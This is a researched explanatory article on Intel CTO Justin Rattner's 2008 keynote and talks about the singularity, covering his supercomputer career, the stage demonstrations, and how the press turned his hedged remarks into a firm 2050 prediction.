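# Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, on the singularity and machine intelligence

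## Who is Justin Rattner, and what did "the singularity" mean in 2008?

Justin Rattner is a computer engineer who worked at the chip maker Intel for four decades and was its chief technology officer (CTO) when the company turned forty in 2008. On 21 August 2008, he gave the last-day keynote at the Intel Developer Forum (IDF), Intel's conference for hardware and software developers, in San Francisco. He spoke about the singularity, by which he meant the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence. In October he returned to the subject in San Jose at the third annual Singularity Summit, held by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. His career in chip making gave him standing to speak about the idea, but it also meant that he worked for a company with a stake in it.

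### An engineer of parallel machines

Rattner earned two degrees in electrical engineering and computer science at Cornell, worked for Hewlett-Packard and Xerox, and joined Intel in 1973. Intel made him its first Principal Engineer in 1979 and its fourth Fellow in 1988, according to the Computer History Museum's *Justin R. Rattner*. The museum dates his time as CTO and head of Intel Labs, the company's research arm, from 2006 to 2013. He may have been appointed earlier, since insideHPC's *Interview With An HPC Pioneer* (2009) places him in the post by 2005. Burt (2013) reported in *Intel's Rattner Resigns as CTO, Head of Intel Labs* that Rattner gave up both jobs in June 2013 because Intel's bylaws bar anyone past 65 from serving as a corporate officer. Intel expected him to return after a leave, in a role it had not yet decided.

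Rattner's reputation rested on supercomputers. In the early 1980s the fastest machines used a few powerful vector processors, each of which applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once. Rattner thought very large numbers of ordinary microprocessors would replace them. In his design, each processor runs its own instructions on its own share of the data and exchanges results with the others over a network. When he presented the idea in 1984 or 1985, he told insideHPC, nine in ten people in the audience thought he had lost his mind. Intel nevertheless set up a supercomputer business, with Rattner as its director of technology. Its Touchstone Delta, which went to the California Institute of Technology in 1991, was for a time the fastest computer in the world.

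*An Overview of the Intel TFLOPS Supercomputer*, by Intel engineers Mattson and Henry, lists the 1990s record holders on Linpack, a benchmark that times a computer solving a large system of linear equations.

| Machine | Year | Billions of operations per second | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel iPSC/860 | 1990 | 2.6 | 128 |
| Intel Delta | 1991 | 13.9 | 512 |
| Thinking Machines CM-5 | 1992 | 59.7 | 1,024 |
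| Intel Paragon | 1993 | 143 | 3,744 |
| Intel Paragon, enlarged | 1994 | 281 | 6,768 |
| Hitachi CP-PACS | 1996 | 368 | 2,048 |
| Intel ASCI Red, three-quarters built | 1996 | 1,060 | 7,264 |
| Intel ASCI Red, complete | 1997 | 1,340 | 9,152 |

The record rose about 515-fold in seven years, mostly because the machines got bigger. The number of processors rose about 71-fold, while the speed of each rose only about sevenfold.

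ASCI Red was the first computer to sustain a trillion operations per second, a rate called a teraflop. The US Department of Energy wanted it to simulate nuclear weapons that it could no longer test. The $55 million machine reached a teraflop in December 1996 at Intel's plant in Beaverton, Oregon. Intel announced the result in *One Trillion-Operations-Per-Second!* (1996), stressing that the machine used the same Pentium Pro processors as many workstations and servers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Intel Unveil Fastest Computer* (1996), engineers had "essentially" wired together thousands of powerful desktop computers.

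Counts of ASCI Red's processors vary with what people counted. The record run used 7,264. Mattson and Henry count 9,216 in the complete machine at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. Sandia's *DOE ASCI Teraflops Computer Fully Running for First Time* gives 9,072, which matches the 4,536 compute nodes at two processors each. An upgrade later brought the total to 9,632 newer chips, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000*. ASCI Red led the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers for three years, on seven lists in a row. It drew 850 kilowatts at its peak, according to Tech Monitor, at a time when a typical desktop computer drew 200 watts.

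At ASCI Red's farewell party in 2006, Rattner admitted that running 10,000 processors together had at first "seemed ludicrous". Designers had predicted a hardware interruption every 27 hours or so, but the machine averaged several hundred hours between them. Rattner shares the credit with many others. Sandia National Laboratories claims the original idea and the operating programs for its own staff in its account of the party, *Sandia's ASCI Red, world's first teraflop supercomputer, is decommissioned*, and Mattson and Henry thank hundreds of Intel engineers for a decade of work. But Rattner was the public face. *R&D Magazine* had already named him Scientist of the Year in 1989 for his work on parallel computing, and ABC World News made him its Person of the Week in the month the machine reached one teraflop.

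Rattner's record makes him a strong source on how to get more computation out of silicon, which he was right about early, when most of his profession disagreed. It is weaker support for a view about intelligence. bit-tech's *Justin Rattner steps down as Intel CTO* (2013) lists his four patents, which cover a data processing system, a scheduler, communication between processors, and the handling of input and output. His prizes were also for computer architecture. He could be wrong about hardware too. In 2009 he told insideHPC that he did not see the graphics processor as a long-term solution for high-performance computing, because it repeated the faults of the vector machines he had beaten. Graphics processors later became the main hardware for training large AI models.

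### What the research chief decided, and what Intel stood to gain

As head of Intel Labs, Rattner directed research on processors, programming, security and communications, and oversaw the labs' funding for universities. Some of that research led to commercial products. In a June 2008 news release, Intel (2008) traced its low-power Atom processor to a small laboratory project called Snocone, and credited work from the 1990s with helping to create the USB connection. Intel as a whole was then spending about $6 billion a year on research.

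Such work was planned a few years ahead. In the June 2008 release, Rattner spoke of change "over the next five years". Looking back at Intel's supercomputers in 2013, he said the company could practically tell customers what performance to expect five to seven years ahead, according to the notes in the IT History Society's *Highlights of Intel's Justin Rattner at CHM* (2013). In the 2008 keynote he looked forty years ahead, well outside the range in which his forecasts had been tested on the job.

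Intel also had a commercial interest in the kind of future Rattner described. A company that sells processors needs customers who want more computation than they already have, and by 2008 an ordinary office computer was fast enough for most office work. Intel kept promoting new uses. When Intel (2007) announced a research chip with 80 processor cores, it named artificial intelligence first among the applications that such speeds might bring to everyday life. Rattner spoke openly about this interest when he promoted an internet of three-dimensional virtual worlds. If that became the normal way to go online, he told insideHPC, nobody would need to worry about who would build the processors, since "everyone will want to be a part of that." This doesn't show that he was insincere or mistaken, but a forecast of ever-growing demand for computing, made at an Intel event, needs support from outside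 the company.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

The oldest version of the idea comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. *Anticipating the singularity* (Wood, 2008), a blog post from the week after the keynote, quotes the passage Good wrote in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

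The argument depends on repeated improvement. It works if each generation of machines can make the next improvement about as easily as the previous generation made the last one, or more easily. If improvements get harder faster than the machines get smarter, the process slows down and there is no explosion, even though the machines are smarter than we are.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematics professor and science-fiction writer, gave the singularity its name in a 1993 essay. He expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge kept Good's feedback loop but emphasized the limits of prediction, writing that past a certain point "our old models must be discarded". Another post, *The Singularity will go mainstream* (Wood, 2008), reports that at the October 2008 summit he still held to 2030,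 barring major disasters, and warned that "classic trendline analysis is seriously doomed". He recommended that planners work through scenarios instead.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, took nearly the opposite view of trend lines. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* used them to predict that the singularity would come in 2045. Rattner presented this version at IDF. According to AnandTech's live notes, he opened with a video of Kurzweil, who compared the singularity to a black hole because nobody can see past the event horizon.

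In the keynote transcript, Rattner calls the singularity "the point at which machine intelligence will surpass human intelligence" and adds that it might be only a few decades away. This definition requires only that machines surpass people. If they then improved slowly, or with people still doing the design work, Rattner's singularity would have happened but Good's would not. Good's could also come first, because a system that was excellent at designing AI but poor at much else might start the feedback loop before anyone would agree that machines had surpassed human intelligence in general.

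The definition also lacks a standard of comparison. Good specified a machine that surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. "Surpass human intelligence" could mean that, or it could mean beating an average adult on most tasks, and the two might arrive many years apart. In 2008 the singularity was often discussed alongside a weaker idea, convergence, in which human and machine intelligence come closer together through more capable machines and more direct links between people and machines. Convergence can go a long way without machines surpassing people.

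### Moore's law and the law of accelerating returns

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling every year, and he projected that it would grow from about 64 to 65,000 by 1975. He later lengthened the doubling period to two years. Intel had a processor with just over a million transistors in 1989 and put 820 million on a single chip in late 2007, according to the Computerworld New Zealand reprint of a July 2008 interview with Rattner. That is one doubling about every 22 months, which fits Moore's slower pace fairly well.

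Under Moore's law, the number of transistors after *t* years is N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T), where N₀ is the starting number and T is the doubling time. Small changes in T make a large difference over the forty years that Rattner's keynote covered. Doubling every two years gives 20 doublings, or a factor of about one million. Doubling every 18 months, the period some people quote, gives a factor of about 100 million.

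The doubling has depended on engineers finding a new way to shrink or rebuild the transistor each time the old way ran out, and no law of physics guarantees that it will continue. According to the IT History Society's notes on his 2013 museum talk, Rattner said that Moore's law had already ended more than once if it refers to a particular manufacturing technology, but that it could last for many decades if it is independent of the underlying technology.

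Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds that information technologies in general improve exponentially and that the pace of progress itself rises, with Moore's law as one instance. Rattner introduced Moore's law to his audience as one of Kurzweil's growth curves and repeated Kurzweil's prediction that the next hundred years will bring something like 20,000 years of progress. The figure follows if the rate of progress doubles every decade. The first decade then counts as 20 years at today's rate, the second as 40, and the tenth as 10,240, for a total of 20,460. The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on "progress" being a single quantity with a measurable rate, which is far less clear than it is for transistor counts.

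Kurzweil accepted that the law had limits. At the October summit, the science journalist John Horgan listed fields that had hardly progressed, including nuclear fusion and gene therapy. Wood reports that Kurzweil agreed that not every technology advances exponentially, but replied that those that turn into information sciences do. The dispute is over whether intelligence is that kind of technology. Transistor counts measure hardware, and Wood, who was sympathetic to the idea, thought software was arguably the biggest unknown.

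### Rattner's statements in order

- July 2008: an interview with *Computerworld*, out by 25 July, when the IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha linked to it in a blog post, Modha (2008), in *Intel*. Rattner had "no question" that technology would bring the two forms of intelligence together, which is a claim of convergence.
- 21 August 2008: the IDF keynote, "Crossing the chasm between humans and machines". In its press release Intel (2008) quoted him on "speculation" that machines could overtake humans in their ability to reason, under a headline about the gap closing by 2050.
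- 25 October 2008: "Countdown to Singularity", a talk at the Singularity Summit. The organisers had promised, in the announcement *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), that he would examine the singularity's plausibility. Wood, who was in the audience, recorded mainly a talk about chips, with breakthroughs likely to keep Moore's law going until at least 2020.
- 25 June 2009: a public conversation with the journalist Kate Greene. The abstract, in the Computer History Museum's *Into the Future* (2009), repeats the press release's wording about machines overtaking humans almost exactly, but as something Rattner "believes" may be approaching.
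- September 2009: an interview with *Network World*, which The Kurzweil Library's *Machines could ultimately match human intelligence, says Intel CTO* (2009) summarised on 23 September. Rattner called it "not inconceivable" that machines would match human intelligence. The longer quotation in ABC News' *Exit Brain, Enter Computer* includes his condition, "assuming all kinds of advances and breakthroughs".

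## What did Rattner say and show in his 2008 Intel keynote?

Intel's *Press Kit* (2008) listed the keynote's slides and a transcript, and all 48 pages of the transcript survive on a mirror site. Rattner said he could have marked Intel's anniversary with a retrospective but would have more fun looking forty years ahead. The forty-year horizon therefore came from the anniversary, not from a calculation of when machines would be ready.

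The keynote opened with a recorded video of Kurzweil, about five minutes long. Shiels quoted its main claim for BBC News in *The dawn of intelligent machines*. The video held that the real question about machines becoming more intelligent than people is "What will it take for us to make it happen?" rather than if or when it will happen. Rattner took up that question and said he would explore what the key technologies might look like. He left Kurzweil to make most of the case that they would lead to machine intelligence.

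Rattner began with the underlying technologies, which were transistors, optical links, radios and wireless power. He then presented robots as an example of machines becoming more like humans, and a headset as an example of humans becoming more like machines. He finished with materials that change shape. Much of the work he showed came from outside Intel or from joint projects.

| Part of the talk | On stage with Rattner | Whose work |
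|---|---|---|
| Future transistors | Mike Garner, Intel | Intel, with university and government partners |
| Light-based links | Brian Koch, a new PhD working with Intel for the summer | Intel and the University of California, Santa Barbara |
| Radios | Jan Rabaey, University of California, Berkeley | Berkeley, plus one radio from Intel's Seattle lab |
| Wireless power | Alanson Sample, an Intel intern and University of Washington student | Intel's Seattle lab, following earlier work at MIT |
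| Robot that collects mugs | Dave Ferguson and Sid Srinivasa ("Srinivasan" in the transcript) | Intel's Pittsburgh lab and Carnegie Mellon University |
| Hand that senses an apple | Joshua Smith, Intel | Intel's Seattle lab |
| Brain-signal headset | Tan Le, Emotiv | Emotiv Systems, a start-up |
| Programmable matter | Jason Campbell, Intel | Intel's Pittsburgh lab, Carnegie Mellon and the US Air Force's research laboratory |

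At the end Rattner told the audience that "we're making steady progress toward Ray Kurzweil's singularity". CNET's Stephen Shankland, in a passage reproduced on a Foresight Institute blog, wrote that Rattner had cited the demonstrations as evidence that the singularity was impending. Most of them are weak evidence for that, because they concerned communication, power or materials. Halfway through the 48-page transcript, after the wireless power demonstration, Rattner himself joked, "Wasn't it supposed to be a talk about machine intelligence and human intelligence", and only then brought on the robots, which take up about ten pages. Nobody on stage described a machine that learns from data, the approach developers used to build the large language models of the 2020s.

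### Light, radio and power

Garner's account of future transistors came first. Singularity Hub, a website that follows such technologies, found "nothing new" in the keynote's discussion of Moore's law, but the next part did include new material.

Faster transistors are of little use if data can't get from chip to chip. Rattner explained that pushing electrons through wires ever faster uses more power and produces more heat, until too few electrons reach the far end for the receiver to detect. Light loses very little energy on the way, and beams do not interfere with one another. But silicon emits light poorly, so it is hard to make a light source on a silicon chip. The Santa Barbara group and Intel worked around this with a hybrid laser. They bonded a piece of indium phosphide, which emits light when a current passes through it, on top of a silicon channel that carries the light away.

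Their first version used the edges of the chip as the laser's mirrors, so no other component could sit beside it. The second, which Koch brought to San Francisco, had mirrors built into the chip, which left room for a modulator, the component that writes data onto a steady beam. The new laser also had gratings that fix its wavelength, so several lasers on one chip could each use a different colour and share a fibre.

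The laser on stage was about a millimetre long, put out 8 milliwatts, and carried 3.2 gigabits per second by switching on and off directly. Koch said that a separate modulator had recently reached 40 gigabits per second. Twenty-five lasers with such modulators would make a link of 25 × 40 = 1,000 gigabits, or one terabit, per second. This projected rate was about 300 times the one demonstrated on stage. (The transcript has "terabyte", eight times as much, and also has bytes instead of bits for the 3.2 figure.)

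This work succeeded. Intel has sold silicon photonics in volume since 2016 and has shipped more than 8 million photonic chips, with over 32 million lasers on them, mostly to connect equipment in large data centres. Intel (2024) then demonstrated a prototype that sits in the same package as a processor. It carries 64 channels of 32 gigabits per second in each direction, or about two terabits per second each way, which is twice Koch's figure. Each fibre carries eight wavelengths, much as Koch had proposed. The prototype used 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit, against about 15 for the plug-in optical modules then in use. At full traffic in both directions, that is roughly 20 watts instead of 60.

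Intel now promotes the technology mainly for AI. At an industry conference in October 2026, it presented photonics as the core architecture for AI data centres, according to Compound Semiconductor's *Intel unveils photonics roadmap*, though operators will probably test it on a small scale first. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Inside optical and the battle for scale* that other companies are moving the same way as copper wiring nears its limits. Of everything in the keynote, the laser has the clearest connection to later AI, since large models run on many processors that must exchange data constantly, but a faster link only lets a computer do more of what its software can already do.

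Rabaey spoke about wireless links. He predicted that within ten years there would be about 1,000 radios per person, small enough to hide in everyday objects. He had brought one that contained a processor and sensors and ran on about 6 microwatts. Rattner then showed one from Intel's Seattle lab that had no battery. It collected energy from its surroundings and turned on when it had enough to send a signal.

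That many radios would run out of spectrum, because regulators assign each band to a fixed user and much of it sits idle. Rabaey proposed "cognitive" radios, which sense which frequencies are free and move to them, and "collaborative" radios, which pass each other's messages along. If the nearest phone tower failed, the phones in the hall could relay calls. A cognitive radio is intelligent only in the sense that it measures, calculates and adjusts. The forecast of a thousand radios for each of some seven billion people was also far too high, since it implied seven trillion radios and the world had nowhere near that many in 2018.

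Next, Sample wirelessly lit a 60-watt bulb from about two feet away. An amplifier drove a large coil, which created an oscillating magnetic field, and a second coil with the same natural frequency absorbed energy from the field. Intel compared this to a singer shattering a glass by hitting its note. Sample reported 75% efficiency, so the transmitter had to supply about 80 watts if the bulb received its full 60. He said that efficiency in ordinary inductive charging falls as soon as the coils move apart, but that with resonant coils it stayed constant over a certain distance before dropping.

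UW CSE's *Intel Moves to Free Gadgets of Their Recharging Cords* (2008) credited the wireless power work to Joshua Smith, who appeared later in the keynote with the robot hand. According to Scientific American's *Intel gets into the wireless electricity game*, the method came from MIT, where researchers had lit a 60-watt bulb the year before with 50% efficiency at six feet and 90% at three. Andre Kurs, first author of the MIT paper, told the magazine that Intel's was the first replication he knew of. He added that the efficiencies are hard to compare because they depend on details such as the size of the coils. Intel's coils were far too big to fit in a laptop.

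Rattner said this was something to look forward to "in the next four years", at least as the transcript has it; given his theme, he may have said forty. Tom's Hardware's *IDF 2008* (2008) considered wireless power "much more in reach" than computers with superior powers of reasoning. It proved slow all the same:

- Intel made a deal with the charging company WiTricity to put magnetic-resonance charging into its devices, which CRN's *Wireless Charging Gets Huge Jolt From Intel's Partnership With WiTricity* expected might finally bring the technology to millions of laptops and tablets.
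- In 2015 Intel showed a desk-bound system that reached a few inches. It had promised a product for 2016, but Fortune (2016) found no sign of one that June, just after four Intel executives had resigned from an industry alliance for wireless charging.
- Dell showed a laptop with wireless charging in 2017. Its processor drew only 4.5 watts, and Dell had no broad plans for more, according to the trade magazine CIO.

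Phones can now charge wirelessly, but they generally have to rest on a charger. The industry's next common standard, for 50 watts, has a target date of 2028, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *Your next iPhone, Pixel, Xiaomi device could wirelessly charge at 50W*. That is less power than Sample sent across two feet of air in 2008. Wireless power has little to do with intelligence, except that a machine without a cord can go to more places.

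### Robots that look for mugs and feel for apples

Ferguson had worked on the driverless car that won the Urban Challenge, a 2007 road race for autonomous vehicles that Intel helped sponsor. He told Rattner that the biggest difficulty had been uncertainty, since nothing on a road happens the same way twice. Kitchens are unpredictable too. Factory robots repeat one programmed movement, but the Pittsburgh group wanted robots that could cope when someone had moved the chairs.

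Their robot, Herb, rolled on stage and collected black plastic mugs from a table. It used a laser scanner to find a route and avoid obstacles, then used a pair of cameras in its elbow to look for objects that matched a stored model of a mug. Herb chose a mug, worked out a stable grip, planned a path for the whole arm, lifted the mug and lowered it into a basket, then went for another. Srinivasa stressed that nobody was steering it. Speed was a major aim of the research, because no one wants to wait twenty minutes for a robot to work out how to pick up a mug.

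Herb's demonstration was the best evidence in the keynote that machines were becoming more intelligent. Herb had to perceive a scene, choose between options and plan, and it did so in public without help. But the task was narrow, because Herb was looking for one kind of object and already had a model of it. Intel said in its press release that the robot could also recognise faces and carry out commands as general as "please clean this mess". In the transcript, Srinivasa calls Herb on stage and points out the mugs to Rattner, but nobody gives the robot a command of that kind. Even if Herb could respond to the phrase, it could do so with a fixed routine for clearing mugs, without knowing what a mess is.

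Smith's robot hand, which had no camera, followed an apple as he moved it, closed on it when he held it still, and passed it to Rattner. Smith called the sense "electric field pre-touch". Electrodes in the hand create a weak electric field, and a slightly conductive object, such as a watery apple, disturbs the field before the hand touches it. Some fish navigate this way. Smith had earlier used the same principle in a car seat for Honda that keeps the airbag from going off when it would do harm.

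The hand also grabbed Smith at one point and let go gently. Its software made the joints behave as if they had springs in them, so that a person could push the arm safely. Shiels had seen an earlier version that identified objects with cameras. A camera can locate an apple across a room but helps much less in the last few centimetres, when the hand blocks the view, so the new sensor was probably meant for that stage. Smith planned next to get more information about shape from the field and to attach the hand to Herb. Both robots had useful abilities that people have without thinking, but neither showed any of the reasoning in which, according to Intel's press release, machines might overtake humans.

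### A headset that reads the scalp

Rattner then turned the question round and asked what people were doing "to make humans more like machines". Kurzweil had pointed out in the video that machines talk to each other at billions of bits per second, and Rattner wanted to know how people could begin to communicate at such speeds. His example was the EPOC, a game controller from Emotiv. Its 16 sensors rest on the scalp and pick up small changes in voltage, and software matches the patterns to more than 30 "detections", such as a smile, a mood or the thought of lifting something. (Intel's press release has Emotiv's chief product officer, Randy Breen, presenting it; in the transcript it is Tan Le, the company's president.)

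A man named Zack wore the headset and played a game in which he scared off spirits by making a frightening face. The colour of the sky changed with his mood. He lifted a rock by thinking about lifting it. He then had to hold the same thought for longer to repair a bridge, but the bridge didn't respond. "Not quite there," said Rattner, who added that he had seen it work, and Zack pointed out that he was doing this in front of 4,000 people.

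Emotiv had run into this trouble before. At a press conference that February, its tester tried to make a block disappear by thought and "utterly failed", according to Engadget's *GDC08* (2008). MIT Technology Review's *Brain Games* (2008) described a June demonstration in which the virtual rock faltered before it rose. It is also doubtful how much of the game ran on brain signals. The headset's sensors also pick up electrical signals from facial muscles, and Scientific American's *Head Games* reported that some of its detections depend on muscle movements. The headset may well have detected Zack's frightening face this way.

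Even a perfect version would have done little for Rattner's problem. Choosing one of 30 signals conveys log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, so a user who chose one every second would send about 5 bits per second. Someone typing four characters a second on a 30-key keyboard sends four times as much. The machines in Kurzweil's comparison are hundreds of millions of times faster. Singularity Hub thought scalp sensors were a poor substitute for implants. The skull blurs together the signals of huge numbers of neurons, while an electrode inside the brain can pick out individual cells. But an implant requires surgery, and Emotiv's product was a toy that Le expected to be in shops within months.

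Emotiv stayed in business but changed its emphasis. Macquarie University's *EMOTIV hits the movies* describes the company as a developer of wearable brain-signal recorders for research, and of software that tracks mental performance and lets people control objects through trained mental commands. The headset is an example of convergence, but it would have shown nothing about whether machines were getting smarter even if the bridge had gone up.

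### Programmable matter

Rattner ended with the idea furthest in the future. Campbell's group wanted to build objects out of millions of tiny robots called catoms, which would move around one another to change the object's shape. A phone could shrink to fit a pocket, then spread out into a screen and keyboard. ITPro's *IDF 2008* (2008) devoted more space to this idea than to all the other demonstrations combined.

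The hardware was at a much earlier stage than the accompanying video suggested. Campbell's first prototypes were cylinders that could move only in two dimensions. Each contained a microprocessor, some memory and a ring of electromagnets, and the cylinders could roll around each other's edges by switching the magnets on and off. Electromagnets don't suit very small devices, so the group was moving to electric fields. It had built tubes one millimetre across and ten millimetres long, and hoped that by the autumn one would carry the circuits to control its own movement. Campbell also showed, for the first time in public, an array of tiny glass hemispheres from an Intel plant in Jerusalem. They were an early step towards a round shell for a catom, made with the same light-based patterning used to make computer chips. They had no processor and could not move.

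Campbell's example was a phone made of two million catoms, each 200 microns (a fifth of a millimetre) across. Packed together, they would fill roughly 11 to 16 cubic centimetres, which would fit in a pocket. He said the same catoms could form a 720p display, which has about 920,000 pixels (1,280 × 720). With one catom per pixel and no gaps, the screen would measure about 26 by 14 centimetres, and there would be enough catoms for only two layers. The whole device, including the keyboard, would be less than half a millimetre thick, and it would still need power and enough strength to hold its shape.

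Campbell's estimate of how long this would take had fallen in four years from 50 years to "a couple more years". Rattner replied, "that's the exponential", and linked it to the singularity. But the estimate reflected Campbell's growing optimism rather than measured progress, and eighteen years later nobody sells a phone made of catoms. Campbell had given part of the reason on stage when he said he could fit plenty of transistors into a catom and was more worried about "some other issues". Moore's law had supplied the computing power, but the remaining problems were mechanical.

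Rattner ended with a video in which children from an Intel education programme imagined the next forty years. He used one of their phrases, "Making the unthinkable possible", to describe what Intel had done for the previous forty years and intended to keep doing.

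## What exactly did Rattner predict, and has it come true?

Rattner confidently predicted that human and machine intelligence would come closer together. He was more cautious about machines surpassing people, a prediction he usually attributed to others or qualified. The year 2050, soon associated with him, came from Intel's press office and reporters.

### His own words

| Occasion | Subject | His words | How firm |
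|---|---|---|---|
| Interview, July 2008 | The two intelligences coming together | "no question in my mind" | Certain, no date |
| Keynote opening, August 2008 | Machines surpassing people | "many people think" | Other people's view, in about 40 years |
| Keynote, after the Kurzweil video | Machines surpassing people | "might be only a few decades away" | His own view, hedged |
| Keynote closing | Machines surpassing people | "ultimately reach that point" | His own view, no date |
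| BBC interview, August 2008 | The two intelligences coming together | "much closer together" | Among the likeliest changes in 40 years |
| Singularity Summit, October 2008 | The singularity | "ever closer" | A direction, no date |
| Interview, September 2009 | Machines matching people | "not inconceivable" | Conditional, no date |

The July interview also contains the earliest date associated with Rattner. Computerworld reported that the lines between human and machine intelligence might begin to blur "perhaps as early as 2012", but that wording is the reporter's, and Rattner gives no year in the quotations. He describes people's thoughts driving what machines do until the boundary "starts to soften", which is a form of convergence that doesn't require an intelligent machine.

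Rattner opened the keynote by asking whether the idea of machines surpassing people sounded "almost too fantastic to believe". He then played Kurzweil's video and, straight afterward, said this "might be only a few decades away", supporting the claim with Kurzweil's argument about exponential progress. Up to this point, he could have been introducing someone else's theory rather than making his own prediction.

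His closing lines are harder to read that way. He told the audience that humans and machines were moving closer together, "to ultimately reach that point where machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence." He didn't say "might" or "many people think", so he did assert at least once that machines would surpass humans, though without a date. He made this sound like the natural end of convergence but gave no argument for the step from convergence to surpassing. Shiels and ITPro both opened with a bold claim, but they ended their quotations from this passage at "cross the chasm", which left out the best evidence that Rattner had made that claim.

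Rattner told the BBC that by "much closer together" he meant better communication in both directions between people and machines. At the summit he again tied the singularity to chips. Grossman (2008), in *Will machines outsmart man?*, a Guardian report, quotes him as saying that "the arc of Moore's law" was bringing it closer.

A year later he was more guarded. According to *Intel CTO* (2010), a repost of his Network World interview, he had "tried to sidestep the question of when" the singularity might occur. He preferred to talk about machines adding to human intelligence, and even that depended on human-machine interfaces improving at an accelerating rate. The headline of HPCwire's *Intel CTO* (2009) that September was also mild: machines "could ultimately match" human intelligence.

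### How 2050 became his date

Forty years after Intel's 2008 anniversary is 2048. Intel rounded this to 2050 in the headline of its press release, where it claimed that the gap between humans and machines "Will Close by 2050". The release opens with a weaker claim, that technology will bring the two "much closer together" by then, which would not require the gap to close.

The release also supplied the quotation that most reporters used, which begins "There is speculation" and describes machines overtaking humans in their ability to reason. Neither the year 2050 nor this quotation appears in the keynote transcript. Companies often prepare such quotations before an event, which would explain the difference, and Rattner presumably approved it. The wording is a little odd for an engineer, because it describes progress as approaching an "inflection point" and accelerating exponentially, but an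 exponential curve bends upwards everywhere and so has no inflection point. Intel used the phrase more loosely. Its former chief executive Andy Grove had made "strategic inflection point" a business term for a moment when a company's circumstances change fundamentally.

Reporters then made the claim firmer in different ways.

- Computerworld's *Intel sees future with shape-shifting robots, wireless power* had Rattner reiterating that the intelligence gap "will largely close" by 2050. The July interview, as reprinted in New Zealand, mentions no gap.
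- Shiels began with Intel predicting that machines "could surpass the peak of human intelligence" by 2050, although the interview further down is about the two coming closer together.
- Smalley (2008), in *Rattner*, wrote that robots "could be" more intelligent than us by 2050. The full headline on bit-tech dropped the "could be".
- Bicheno (2008), in *Intel demonstrates wireless power*, reported that Rattner had "kicked-off" with the quotation about speculation. In the transcript he begins by thanking the audience for staying until the third day.
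- The Register's *Intel CTO demos building blocks of shapeshifting robots* (2008) put the singularity "as little as 50 years away", ten years later than everyone else.

The worst distortion was a misquotation in Iain Thomson's *Intel predicts AI within forty years*, published by techpartner.news, which had Rattner say "It's in that future that machines from Intel will surpass human intelligence". According to the transcript, he said that "many people think that machine intelligence will surpass human intelligence". The published version omits "many people think" and promotes Intel. Perhaps Thomson had written "machine intel" in his notes and later expanded it wrongly. The story looks hurried, since it also misspells Rattner's name and reports 20 lasers where the researcher on stage said 25. TechCentral.ie's *Intel predicts AI within forty years* (2008) ran the same quotation, which made it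 appear to have a second source.

The date came from a company anniversary, but by October others were presenting it as Rattner's own view. *Singularity Summit 2008*, from the event's organisers, advertised him as having explained "why he thinks" the gap will close by 2050, but the sentence it quoted in support credits the idea to "many people". Grossman then listed him among the forecasters, with Vinge predicting 2030, Kurzweil 2045 and Rattner "before 2050".

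Some commentators were unimpressed. In a passage that Jim reproduced for the Foresight Institute, CNET's Shankland found Intel so bullish that he hoped it had "warned the Luddites and pessimists away at the door". Jim himself took the talk as a sign that the idea was gaining support. Tom's Hardware recalled that most of the ideas in Intel's earlier visionary keynotes had "disappeared and no one really noticed or cared", including a camera that would read a speaker's lips to improve voice recognition. The site called the pitch for computers that reason better than people "rather controversial".

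### What he said about danger

Several reporters treated the talk as a warning, mostly as a joke. The Register ended its article by imagining a killer robot that runs on electricity from a farm of captive humans. The talk reminded Bicheno of *Terminator* and *The Matrix*. Smalley imagined the robot hand closing around his neck and wrote that it grabbed Rattner's arm on stage, though it actually grabbed Joshua Smith.

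Rattner joked that he wasn't sure he would want Herb, the mug-collecting robot, running around his house, and that the brain-signal headset was "scary". He introduced programmable matter by mentioning Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, which he described as a book about tiny robots that work together to form objects. He didn't mention that the swarm in the novel escapes from its makers and kills people. In the 48 pages, he never discusses how people would control machines more intelligent than themselves, or what might happen if they couldn't.

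People were already discussing the risks of advanced AI in 2008. Nine days after the keynote, Wood wrote that whether people could make the outcome good rather than disastrous was a bigger question than when it would come. In the comments, he and his readers discussed "Friendly AI", a research programme that aimed to build concern for humans into an AI before it became superhuman. The October summit had "Risk" in its subtitle, and its hosts said they studied both the benefits and the risks of advanced AI.

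Neither Wood nor Grossman reports Rattner saying anything about danger there, but their accounts are selective, so he may have touched on it. Wood's notes are about transistors and radios, and when a reader asked about limits on communication, Wood replied that he had struggled to keep up. The Computer History Museum's abstract of the 2009 conversation lists social interaction, robotics and semiconductors among the topics, without any mention of risk, but a short abstract leaves out much of an hour's discussion.

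He came nearest in 2005, when Intel quoted him on computers that would know their users and anticipate their wishes. These would need enough intelligence to act on people's behalf "while doing no harm in the process". This fairly describes what people now want from AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users. But he offered it as a product requirement and didn't explain how anyone would meet it.

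### The body, the home and the virtual world

Rattner's medical forecasts were wrong about timing and partly wrong about the kind of device. Computerworld reported that he expected nanoscale machines to travel through the body, repairing organs and unclogging arteries, and sensors to float inside it and alert doctors to trouble. Millions of people with diabetes now wear sensors that send glucose readings to a phone, but these stay on the arm or belly, with a thin probe under the skin. Machines that clear arteries are still experimental. In November 2025, a team at ETH Zurich reported in *Science* that it had used magnets to steer a drug-carrying capsule, intended for treating stroke, through the blood vessels of pigs. The capsule was about as big as a grain of sand, far larger than nanoscale, and the researchers steered it from outside the body.

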